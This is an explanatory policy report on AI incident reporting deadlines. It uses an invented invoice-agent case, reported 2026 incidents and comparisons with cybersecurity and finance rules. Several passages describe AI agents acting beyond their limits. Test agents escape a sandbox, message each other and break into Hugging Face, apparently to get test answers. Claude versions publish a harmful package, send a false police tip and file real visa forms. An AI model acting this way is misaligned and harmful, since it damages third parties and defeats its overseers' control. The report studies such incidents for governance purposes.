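# Designing Incident Reporting Deadlines for Fast-Moving AI Failures

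## What a reporting clock consists of and what it is for

An incident reporting rule requires an organisation to tell someone, usually a public authority, within a set time that something has gone wrong. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have long had such rules, and lawmakers in the European Union, California and elsewhere have begun to write them for artificial intelligence (AI). A reporting clock is the whole rule: which incidents an organisation must report, what event starts the time running, how soon the first report is due, what it must contain, who receives it and what must follow. The deadline controls less of the delay than one might expect, although it is the most visible part of the rule.

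### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose a company runs an AI agent overnight to match invoices against payments. (An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as opening files or logging in to other systems.) At 02:00 the agent finds a supplier's password in a shared folder. Nobody has told it to use the password, but it logs in to the supplier's system and starts changing records. At 09:00 a monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual traffic, and the alert joins a queue. At 15:00 an engineer reads the agent's log and understands what it has been doing, and at 15:30 the engineer shuts it down. At 18:00 the company's incident manager decides the event is serious enough to fall under the reporting rule. The company sends a short report to the authority at 10:00 the next morning. At 14:00 the authority warns the supplier and other companies that run the same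 agent.

| Timestamp | In the example | What happens | Hours since the previous timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 02:00 | The incident begins | – |
| Detection | 09:00 | The organisation responsible gets its first alert or observation | 7 |
| Awareness | 15:00 | The organisation knows, or has reasonable grounds to believe, that a reportable incident has happened | 6 |
| Classification | 18:00 | The organisation decides that the event meets the threshold for reporting | 3 |
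| First notice | 10:00, day two | The organisation sends its short initial report | 16 |
| Action by the recipient | 14:00, day two | Somebody does something with the report | 4 |

The total delay is the sum of the intervals:

total delay = (detection − occurrence) + (awareness − detection) + (classification − awareness) + (first notice − classification) + (action − first notice)

= 7 + 6 + 3 + 16 + 4 = 36 hours

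The seven hours before the alert are the detection lag, and the 19 hours from awareness to the first notice are the reporting lag. Stages can happen at almost the same time. For example, an engineer who happens to be watching the agent at 02:00 detects and understands the problem in the same minute.

Whether the company's first notice meets a 24-hour deadline depends on which event starts the clock. If the clock starts at awareness, the notice is due at 15:00 on day two, and the company has five hours to spare. If it starts at classification, the company has eight hours to spare. The notice is an hour late if the clock starts at detection and eight hours late if it starts at occurrence.

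For a company that complies, the most that a deadline can guarantee is this:

total delay ≤ (start event − occurrence) + deadline + (action − first notice)

The deadline does not limit the time before the start event or the time the report spends in the recipient's inbox. If the 09:00 alert had come three weeks later, the company could still have met a 24-hour deadline counted from awareness, despite a total delay of more than three weeks. Delays that long do happen. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a model the AI developer Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and that the company detected it only in late September. Halving the deadline also does not halve the delay. In the invented case, a deadline of 12 hours from awareness would bring the notice forward to 03:00 and save seven of the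 36 hours, provided that someone at the authority reads it then.

Containment, the action that stops the incident, is timed separately and is not part of the sum. Here it happened at 15:30, eighteen and a half hours before the first notice.

In practice, these timestamps can be ambiguous. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) points out that the European Commission's report template has fields for a start date, an end date and a date of detection but does not formally define them. The "end" could be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. It is also unclear whether a failure that recurs, or one that appears in many deployments of the same model, counts as one incident or many, which matters if each incident starts its own clock. One modest remedy the paper mentions is to have reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown.

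Finance has gone further in standardising the record. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published its *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* in 2025. FIRE has fields for the time of occurrence (if known), detection, resolution, closure, the report itself and the next expected update. It has no dedicated field for when a firm became aware of an incident or classified it. An authority could therefore work out how long an incident took to detect, but could not check whether the firm had met a deadline counted from awareness.

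### The parts of a clock

The invented rule needs six parts. A threshold determines which incidents must be reported, so that the break-in at the supplier counts but the thousand small errors an invoice agent makes in a year do not. A start event sets the clock running, and a deadline sets how long it runs. The other three parts are the report's contents, its recipient and the follow-up.

The contents of a report have to suit what people know when they file it. The Financial Stability Board observes that early in an incident, a firm may not be able to tell what kind of incident it has, and heavy reporting demands can distract it from containing the effects. The Board therefore wants authorities to require at the outset only the information they need to do their job. Of the 87 items of information in FIRE, the Board's reporting format, 39 are optional at every stage.

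Who receives the report matters as much as the deadline. The supplier in the example heard nothing until 14:00 on day two because the company reported only to the authority. If the rule had also required the company to tell the affected party, meaning anyone outside the company whose systems, data or interests the incident touches, the supplier could have heard four hours sooner, when the authority received the report, and perhaps much earlier than that.

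Follow-up reports correct and complete the first notice. FIRE has three phases: an initial report, intermediate reports until the firm resolves the incident, and a final report with causes and remedies. A firm may send more than one final report and can reopen an incident it thought it had resolved.

These parts have to be set together. A short deadline is workable only if the first notice can contain little detail, and an authority can accept such a notice only if more information will follow. Because the company decides how to classify an incident, a deadline that runs from classification lets the company choose when the clock starts.

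### What the reports are for

How short a deadline should be depends on how the report will be used, which the field has not settled. Sidhu and colleagues list the purpose of incident reports among the field's open problems.

The fullest treatment of the question comes from Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, who studied reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, from nuclear power and aviation to pesticides and dams. Their framework has seven dimensions:

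- the policy goal
- who submits reports and who receives them
- the type of incident (safety, security or rights)
- how far the risk has materialised, from a mere hazard to actual harm
- whether reporting is mandatory or voluntary
- who knows the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does afterwards, such as sharing the information, carrying out an audit or taking regulatory action

Timing is not one of the seven. They offer two options for the policy goal: safety learning, which means using past incidents to prevent future ones, and accountability, which means holding somebody responsible for harm. They report that systems serving both are rare because the two goals tend to call for opposite designs. For example, a company will not volunteer its mistakes to a regulator that may fine it for them.

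A reporting deadline can also serve two more urgent purposes: warning others who may be hit and getting help. Wei and Heim do not list either as a policy goal, though they note that an early report lets a government judge whether it needs to respond. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body of AI developers, separates three activities by timing and purpose. Information sharing is continuous and serves collective learning, incident reporting happens afterwards within a defined window and serves oversight, and incident response happens in real time and serves containment. Under that scheme, warnings and calls for help would mostly belong to response, outside the reporting rule. That works if the company calls the supplier voluntarily, but the company in the example did not, and mandatory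 rules exist largely for such companies.

Nobody seems to have measured how fast a report loses its value for each purpose. The rough order is fairly clear all the same.

Warnings lose their value fastest. The supplier could have changed its password at any time after 02:00, but by the time it heard, the agent had been off for almost a day and the supplier could only look for damaged records. The other companies that run the same agent also run it at night, so they needed the warning before 02:00 on day two. The actual notice came eight hours too late, and even a notice sent at the 12-hour deadline would have come an hour too late. How long a warning stays useful therefore depends on how soon the failure can happen again, which may be within hours or less for software that many companies run at once.

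Help is useful only while the danger lasts. Help with stopping the invoice agent would have been useful only until 15:30, before the company had decided that it had something to report. Other incidents continue after the organisation shuts off access to the system. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, gives the example of people misusing AI systems to run disinformation campaigns or develop biological weapons, which may need an urgent government response. A developer can close such a user's account, but it cannot find or arrest the user. The authority therefore needs the report within hours in these cases too, even though the developer has done everything it can on its own systems.

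A report remains useful as evidence for much longer. As long as the logs survive, a regulator can use it months later to investigate whether the company was careless. A short deadline helps accountability in a different way, by putting the company's account on record before anybody has had much time to polish it. There is some evidence that a duty to report changes behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari of laws that make firms report cybersecurity incidents to the state attorney general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% under such laws, perhaps because firms became more careful. This result concerns the duty to report, so it doesn't show whether a three-day deadline would work better than a thirty-day one. A company that has to report quickly, with its lawyers involved, also has a strong incentive to write little. As Hoefer notes, a candid report may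 set out what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which is information a plaintiff or a prosecutor would want.

Reports meant for learning can wait longest, because learning draws on many reports together and benefits more from complete accounts than quick ones. The usual model is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs on behalf of the aviation regulator. NASA does not regulate airlines, and it removes identifying details from the reports. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim report that when the rail regulator copied the idea, only 23 of some 800 railroad companies took part. Copying the design therefore does not guarantee the trust that the aviation system relies on. FMF warns against timelines too short for thorough analysis. It speaks for companies that would have to do the reporting, but its point seems right where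 the purpose is learning. Learning still cannot wait indefinitely, because a lesson that arrives a year late may concern a model that nobody runs any more.

A single report with a single deadline cannot suit all of these uses. Wei and Heim suggest a phased mandate for severe AI incidents, under which an organisation would report shortly after discovering the incident and could amend the report as it investigates.

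### Incidents, near misses and control incidents

The definition of an AI incident in a reporting rule determines who must report, but people disagree about what it should cover. Sidhu and colleagues find two positions. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, requires actual harm: the development, use or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also includes "near harm". Wei and Heim also count near misses as incidents. Current laws differ on this point. Rules are easier to draft if they separate near misses from actual harm, since a drafter may want a longer deadline for near misses, or none.

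A near miss is an event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Suppose the invoice agent had found the password and was preparing to use it when the job hit its time limit. Nothing happened to the supplier, but the next run might well have gone further. If the agent had tried the password and failed, the case would be harder to classify, because the attempt itself arguably broke the limits on its task. Whether near misses must be reported greatly affects the number of reports. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 times as many near misses as harmful events. These figures come from medicine, and those for AI may be different.

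The term "control incident" comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from three US agencies, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The guidelines use "super intelligence", the current administration's term for AI. They define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures by which the operator defines the task or keeps it under human oversight. It need not affect anybody outside the company. If the agent had logged in to the supplier's system, looked around and changed nothing, there would still be a control incident, even though there might be no harm of the kind the OECD's definition covers. Serious harm can also occur without a control incident, as when a chatbot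 feeds a user's delusions without crossing any limit its operator has set.

NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) similarly separates AI as the object of an attack from AI as the subject that causes harm, but its second group is broader than control incidents and includes people who misuse a working system. The test for a control incident is whether the AI system's actions were "uninstructed". If an outsider had hidden text in an invoice telling the agent to use the password (known as prompt injection), the agencies would treat the agent's actions as instructed, and the attack, not a loss of control, as the primary cause.

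One event can be both kinds at once. For the supplier, the invoice agent's visit is an ordinary cybersecurity incident, an unauthorised login, and it may start a second clock under a different law. The company that runs the agent cannot tell from the 09:00 alert whether the agent was hijacked or misbehaved on its own. Somebody has to read the logs, and perhaps the invoices, to find out. The Financial Stability Board separates the type of an incident from its cause largely for this reason, because a firm can often say early on that it has had a data breach, while the cause may not be clear until a review after the event. If a reporting threshold depends on whether anyone instructed the agent, the company has to establish the cause before it can tell whether the threshold has been met.

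## How fast AI incidents unfold and how late they are noticed

In the invented case, the company got its first alert seven hours after its agent broke in. In the real incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, the harmful actions lasted from a moment to a few days, and the companies mostly noticed them weeks or months later. Once they understood what had happened, they usually told the affected parties within days.

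### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. Most times in this timeline (all UTC) come from OpenAI's 2026 technical report on the incident. The start and end of the recorded attack come from a Hugging Face summary reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

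| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents write their first known stray file to a software store inside OpenAI |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message there for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents use the store to reach the internet; around this time an internal team observes the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
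| 5 July, 19:50 | Responders open a security incident after the store breaks down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first gives up internal data |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action in the reconstruction |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in, without knowing who was behind it |
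| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

The reconstruction comes from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July. An animated replay released with it counts 17,613 actions, including those in a first stage in which the agents set up a base on a third party's system. That averages one action every 22 seconds over four and a half days. Daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* rose from 1,135 on 10 July to 7,677 the next day, or one every 11 seconds. Most of the actions failed, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). Even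 so, the agents went from their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face noticed the incident first, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, dates the detection only to "earlier this week". That puts detection two to five days after the first internal data got out. The agents had spread through the company's systems over a weekend, and the company says it has since improved its alerting so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day. An earlier alert may have waited until Monday, though the company doesn't say so.

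How long OpenAI took to detect the incident depends on what counts as the incident. If it began with the first recorded action on 9 July, and the alert of 19 July counts as detection, the lag was ten days. But that alert concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody there connected it with Hugging Face. If the incident began on 26 May, when agents used the store to reach the internet, the lag was close to zero, because a team saw some of this activity at around that time. OpenAI then took another 55 days to find evidence that its agents had broken into another company, though for the first 46 of those days the break-in had not yet happened.

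A reporting deadline counted from the first observation would therefore have started running in May, when there was no break-in to report, and one counted from awareness of the break-in would have started on 20 July, a week after it ended. The date that might have mattered most is 5 July, when responders opened a security incident after finding that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. This was more than five days before any internal data left Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that incident response leaders did not see the significance of the agents' messages to one another at that time, and it concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

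On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because the intruder had used them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, singles this out as the moment when OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Each company held evidence that the other needed, and they matched it only because OpenAI happened to contact Hugging Face about the credentials. An authority that had received detailed reports from both might have matched it sooner.

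OpenAI then told Hugging Face the same day and the public the day after, so the reporting lag was about a day at most. Containment was slower, with five and a half hours passing between the alert on 19 July and the first attempts to stop the tests. In that time, agents gained control of more of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI reported that all work with the model family was shut down by 23 July, but then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

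### Anthropic's searches of its own records

Anthropic found most of its incidents by searching old records, so the detection lags depend largely on when it decided to look.

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted the first search. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day. In each, a version of its AI model Claude had gained access to a real organisation's systems after Anthropic had told it that it was in a simulation without internet access. The earliest incident dated from April, about three months before the review. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. At that point it was still trying to reach one of the three, and the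 other two had not noticed anything.

In one of these incidents, Claude published a harmful software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The registry's own security systems removed the package after about an hour, long before Anthropic or its testing partner knew it existed.

The search also missed a fourth break-in, from January, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff found it only in August, at least six months after it happened, while they were collecting records for METR, an outside evaluation group. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first filter had picked out, and found no other case as serious.

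Anthropic later found less serious cases. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers four kinds of behaviour, including the submission of sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, and that it notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. The post doesn't name the agencies, but press reports identify two.

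At about 11:30 pm on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented witness account of a real unsolved killing, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic found it in its logs 72 days later, on 28 September. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police heard about it on 7 October, nine days after that. The tip had landed in spam and no investigator had seen it, which kept the harm small but also meant the police were unlikely ever to discover it themselves.

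The police called the 81-day delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to report it. If it had called the police within an hour of finding the tip on 28 September, the delay would still have been 72 days. If it had found the tip within a week and still taken nine days to report it, the police would have known within 16 days.

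The other agency was the State Department. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that Anthropic's agents sent it 20 incomplete visa applications after the practice sites meant for the test failed to load. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) dates one application to May and the other 19 to August. The department had not processed any of them when Anthropic found them. US officials learned of them in early October, at least four months after the first was sent. Neither article gives the date of discovery, so it is unclear how much of that delay passed before Anthropic noticed the applications. Anthropic had begun searching its records before the August applications were sent, but the first search covered only hacking tests. If anyone had noticed the May application when it was sent, the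 company might have prevented the other 19.

### Two failures of automated trading

Trading software can fail much faster than any of these agents did. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described one such failure in its 2013 order against the broker Knight Capital. On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight's order-routing system was handling 212 small customer orders when a fault made it send millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. Those millions of orders led to more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

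In 2012, Knight had signs of trouble that nobody recognised, as did the company in the 2026 incident. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 emails that referred to an error in the router. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 took about half an hour. The SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report on it that September. At 2:32 p.m., a large trader started an automated programme to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The main share indices, already down more than 4% on the day, fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from the shares' values moments before.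 By about 3:00 p.m., most prices were back to normal.

Everybody in the market could see the crash as it happened, but the two regulators took almost five months to explain it. A report to an authority could hardly have limited the losses in either case, since the damage was over before anyone could have written one. Only an automatic halt or a quick shutdown is fast enough to limit such losses.

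### The lags side by side

The detection lag for OpenAI and for Hugging Face starts at the first recorded action that fell under that company's responsibility. This was 9 July for OpenAI, when its agents first acted, and 11 July for Hugging Face, when data left the company. If a company has given only the date it found an incident, the reporting lag starts on that date.

| Case | Harmful activity | Detection lag | Reporting lag |
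|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | About half an hour | Minutes at most | Not applicable |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 45 minutes | None: unread warnings began 89 minutes before trading opened | Not applicable |
| Intrusion seen by Sysdig, May 2026 | Under an hour | Unknown | Unknown |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, as the affected party | About two and a half days | 2–5 days | At most 3 days, to the public |
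| The same break-in, for OpenAI | Four and a half days | 10 days | Same day to Hugging Face, 1 day to the public |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | About an hour for the package, unknown for the rest | About 3 months for the earliest | 3 days, for the two organisations it could reach |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | Unknown | At least 6 months | Under 6 weeks |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | A single form | 72 days | 9 days |
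| Visa applications | 20 forms, from May to August | Unknown | Unknown; at least 4 months in total for the first form |

The table only partly supports Hugging Face's statement in its disclosure that AI-driven attack tools operate "at machine speed". Knight's system made nearly 1,500 trades a second, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face together averaged one action every 22 seconds. The agents had to find their way through unfamiliar systems, and most of what they tried failed. But they kept going all weekend, which a small team of human intruders might not have done.

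Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes a faster intrusion, which the security company Sysdig observed on 10 May 2026. An AI agent carried out every step after the initial break-in and was copying a database in under an hour. One case is little evidence of how fast intruders usually move, but it shows that an AI agent can steal data before most companies would have held their first meeting about the intrusion.

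The speed and volume of the actions also make it harder to work out what happened. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 log entries to read, and it says AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days. The commercial models it first tried refused to process the attack data, so it switched to an open model on its own machines. A company that reads such logs by hand may need days to get from detection to awareness.

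In the attack on Hugging Face, about 50 hours passed between the first recorded action on 9 July and the first loss of internal data. A warning within 24 hours of that first action would have come in time to help, but OpenAI did not know there was anything to warn about.

There are too few cases to calculate a typical detection lag, and they are biased in both directions. The table can include only incidents that somebody has found, and undiscovered ones may already have longer lags than any of these. Affected parties can't be relied on to find them, since the police and at least two of the organisations that Claude broke into had noticed nothing. On the other hand, the OpenAI and Anthropic cases come from tests, and in the hacking tests the companies had switched off safeguards that they use in their products. OpenAI says that its production safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face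 attack, and Anthropic says that its own would have blocked the behaviour in the first three break-ins. If they are right, similar incidents in products should be noticed sooner. However, both companies are judging their own products, and other developers may have published less because they have looked less.

### Harms without a clear beginning

Measuring the lags above requires a starting point for each incident, and the events inside OpenAI have no obvious one. Agents wrote a stray file in April, left messages in May, reached the internet two weeks later and took administrator control in late June. Each step made the next one easier, and a reasonable person could date the incident from any of them.

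Some harms never produce an event that anyone could put a time to. Suppose a company uses an AI system to screen job applicants. It passes 30% of younger applicants and, after an update, only 27% of equally qualified older ones. No single rejection looks wrong. The harm is visible only in the statistics, and the company needs a certain number of applicants before it can tell the difference from chance. For a standard statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of catching a real difference, the number needed in each group is roughly

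n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. With 30% and 27%, this comes to about 3,550 applicants in each group. If 100 people from each group apply every week, the company needs about 35 weeks of data. By then the system will have turned away roughly 106 older applicants whom it would otherwise have passed.

If the pass rate for older applicants had dropped to 20%, three weeks would have been enough to detect it. The formula squares the gap, so a gap half as large takes about four times as long to detect. Mild harms that affect many people therefore take a long time to detect even at a company that monitors its system well, and often longer at a company that runs the test once a year.

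It is also hard to say when such a company becomes aware of a problem. It has a 50% chance of seeing a statistically significant difference after about 17 weeks, and an 80% chance after 35 weeks. At some point in those months it has reasonable grounds to believe that something is wrong, but statisticians could disagree in good faith about which week that happens.

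## Reporting deadlines in cybersecurity and finance

Lawmakers who want AI incidents reported have mostly borrowed existing rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the EU, and found that their reporting duties run through channels built for other purposes. Cybersecurity and finance are natural places to borrow from because their deadlines already run in hours. Deadlines under the main rules range from one hour to four business days, but they start from different events, so a four-hour deadline can produce a later report than a 24-hour one.

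### Nine clocks

Five of the rules below concern cybersecurity. NIS2 is the EU's directive for organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers anyone in the EU who controls personal data. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) is a 2022 US statute that is not yet in operation. India's national response team, CERT-In, issued a direction in April 2022 that applies to almost every company and public body. China's measures, in force since 1 November 2025, apply to anyone who runs a network there.

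The other four come from finance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. US banking regulators have had a 36-hour rule since 2022. The SEC's two rules are Regulation SCI, which covers exchanges, clearing houses and similar market infrastructure, and Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which covers publicly listed companies.

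| Rule | Start event | First notice | What the first notice must contain | Later reports | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Awareness of a significant incident | Early warning within 24 hours | Whether the organisation suspects a malicious or unlawful act, and whether other countries may feel the effects | Fuller notification within 72 hours of awareness; updates on request; final report one month after the notification, or a progress report then and a final report within a month of handling the incident | National response team or other competent authority |
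| GDPR | Awareness of a personal data breach | 72 hours, where feasible | Nature of the breach, rough numbers of people and records, a contact, likely consequences, remedies | Missing details in phases, without undue further delay | Data protection authority; also the people concerned if the risk to them is high |
| CIRCIA (not yet in operation) | Reasonable belief that a covered incident has occurred; for ransoms, the payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransoms | So far as available: systems and operations affected, dates, weaknesses exploited, methods, data taken, clues to the attacker | Prompt supplements until the incident is over | The cybersecurity agency CISA |
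| CERT-In direction | Noticing the incident or hearing of it from somebody else | 6 hours | Time, systems affected and symptoms, so far as known | Further details within a reasonable time | CERT-In |
| China's measures | Discovery, on the usual reading, of an incident graded "relatively major" or worse | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 for central government bodies, 4 for others | The organisation and its systems; time, place, type, grade and harm; steps taken so far | Cause, outlook and traces of the attacker when known; summary report within 30 days of the end of handling | Sector regulator and police; the department's own cyber office; or the provincial cyberspace administration, in that order |
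| DORA | Classification as major, with a second limit from awareness | 4 hours from classification and at most 24 from awareness | Times of detection and classification, description, criteria met, countries affected, how the firm found out | Intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notice; final report within a month of the latest intermediate one | National financial supervisor |
| 36-hour rule | The bank's determination that a notifiable incident has occurred | 36 hours | Nothing specified; a phone call or email will do | None | The bank's main federal regulator |
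| Regulation SCI | Responsible staff have a reasonable basis to conclude that an event has occurred | Immediately, then in writing within 24 hours | In writing: the event and systems affected; so far as available, who is affected, market impact, steps taken, expected end | Regular updates; an interim report at 30 days if the matter is still open; final report within 5 business days of closing it | SEC, and usually affected members of the exchange |
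| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | The company's finding that an incident is material | 4 business days | Nature, scope and timing; actual or likely material impact | Amended filing within 4 business days of establishing a missing fact | The public |

The thresholds vary as much as the deadlines. India's CERT-In lists twenty types of incident, while DORA uses numerical severity criteria. CERT-In's list includes attacks on AI systems but not harm that an AI system causes on its own. The financial rules other than Form 8-K clearly cover ordinary breakdowns as well as attacks, which makes them a closer model for AI systems that fail without an intruder. The SEC proposed extending Regulation SCI to the largest brokers in 2023 but withdrew the proposal in June 2025, leaving brokers such as Knight Capital outside the regulation.

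### Deadlines that may change

Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022, but no private company has had to report under it yet because CISA has not issued the final rule. CISA missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and a later target of May 2026, according to *US* (Poireault, 2026), which also gives an industry estimate that the rule will cover about 316,000 organisations. CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 10 November that the review was still pending and that only federal civilian agencies had to report to CISA.

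The statute sets the 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines, so CISA cannot lengthen them. It has more discretion over who must report and what counts as an incident. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (Wiley, 2026) notes that the text under review is not public and that it is unclear how far CISA has moved from its 2024 draft. CISA also faces pressure over overlapping reporting requirements. Poireault counts 72,000 defence contractors that already report cyber incidents to the Department of Defense under their contracts and would fall under CIRCIA too.

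In November 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing the GDPR's rules on reporting data breaches. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* explains that organisations would report only breaches that pose a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. The EU's data protection authorities supported both changes in February 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. Because these authorities read the reports, their support is some evidence that waiting an extra day hinders their work little.

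The same proposal would leave NIS2's deadlines unchanged, as Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains, and would mainly change where reports are sent. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, so the 72-hour deadline still applies for now.

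Five financial trade associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to abolish Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, according to freewritings.law's *SIFMA and Other Industry Groups Petition SEC for Rescission of Cybersecurity Disclosure* (2025). They repeated the request in April 2026 and asked for a much narrower rule if the SEC would not drop it, according to freewritings.law. Their members include companies that have to file, but the SEC is likely to be receptive. DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025) cites the Commission's new Republican majority as one reason the rule's future is uncertain.

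### The same incident under each rule

The invented case of the invoice agent makes the differences easier to see. Suppose the agent broke in at 02:00 on a Monday. The company got its first alert at 09:00, understood it at 15:00 and classified the event as serious at 18:00. Suppose also that every rule applied to the company and the event met every threshold.

| Rule | First notice due |
|---|---|
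| China, ordinary operators | Monday 13:00 if the alert counts as discovery, 19:00 if understanding it does |
| Regulation SCI | Monday 15:00 by phone, Tuesday 15:00 in writing |
| CERT-In | Monday 15:00 or 21:00, on the same two readings |
| DORA | Monday 22:00 |
| NIS2 | Tuesday 15:00 |
| 36-hour rule | Wednesday 06:00 |
| GDPR and CIRCIA | Thursday 15:00 |
| Form 8-K | End of Friday |

Other companies ran the same agent overnight and needed a warning before 02:00 on Tuesday. Only the first four rules would have gotten a report to an official by then. On the stricter reading, the deadline under China's measures would have fallen two hours before anyone at the company knew what the alert meant.

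If the incident manager had taken until 18:00 on Thursday to classify the event, NIS2's deadline would still have been Tuesday at 15:00. The 36-hour rule would have given the company until Saturday morning, and Form 8-K until the following Wednesday. DORA's deadline would also have moved, to 22:00 on Thursday. DORA has a 24-hour limit, but the detailed rules make an exception when a firm classifies an incident as major only after the first day. The firm then has four hours from classification, however late that is.

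In practice, not all of these rules would have applied to the company, because they were written mainly for organisations that suffer an incident in their own systems, data or services. The agent entered the supplier's systems, so under most of the rules the duty to report would have fallen on the supplier, which did not know about the incident. This leaves a gap, because a company whose agent damages somebody else's systems while its own keep working may have no duty to report.

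### A short notice first, then the details

Most of the rules let an organisation report before it understands the incident, and they require less information in earlier reports. NIS2's early warning contains little more than whether the organisation suspects that the incident was malicious or could affect other countries. The severity assessment is due within 72 hours, and the root cause in the final report. Under the 36-hour rule, a bank can comply by phoning its regulator to say that its payment system is down.

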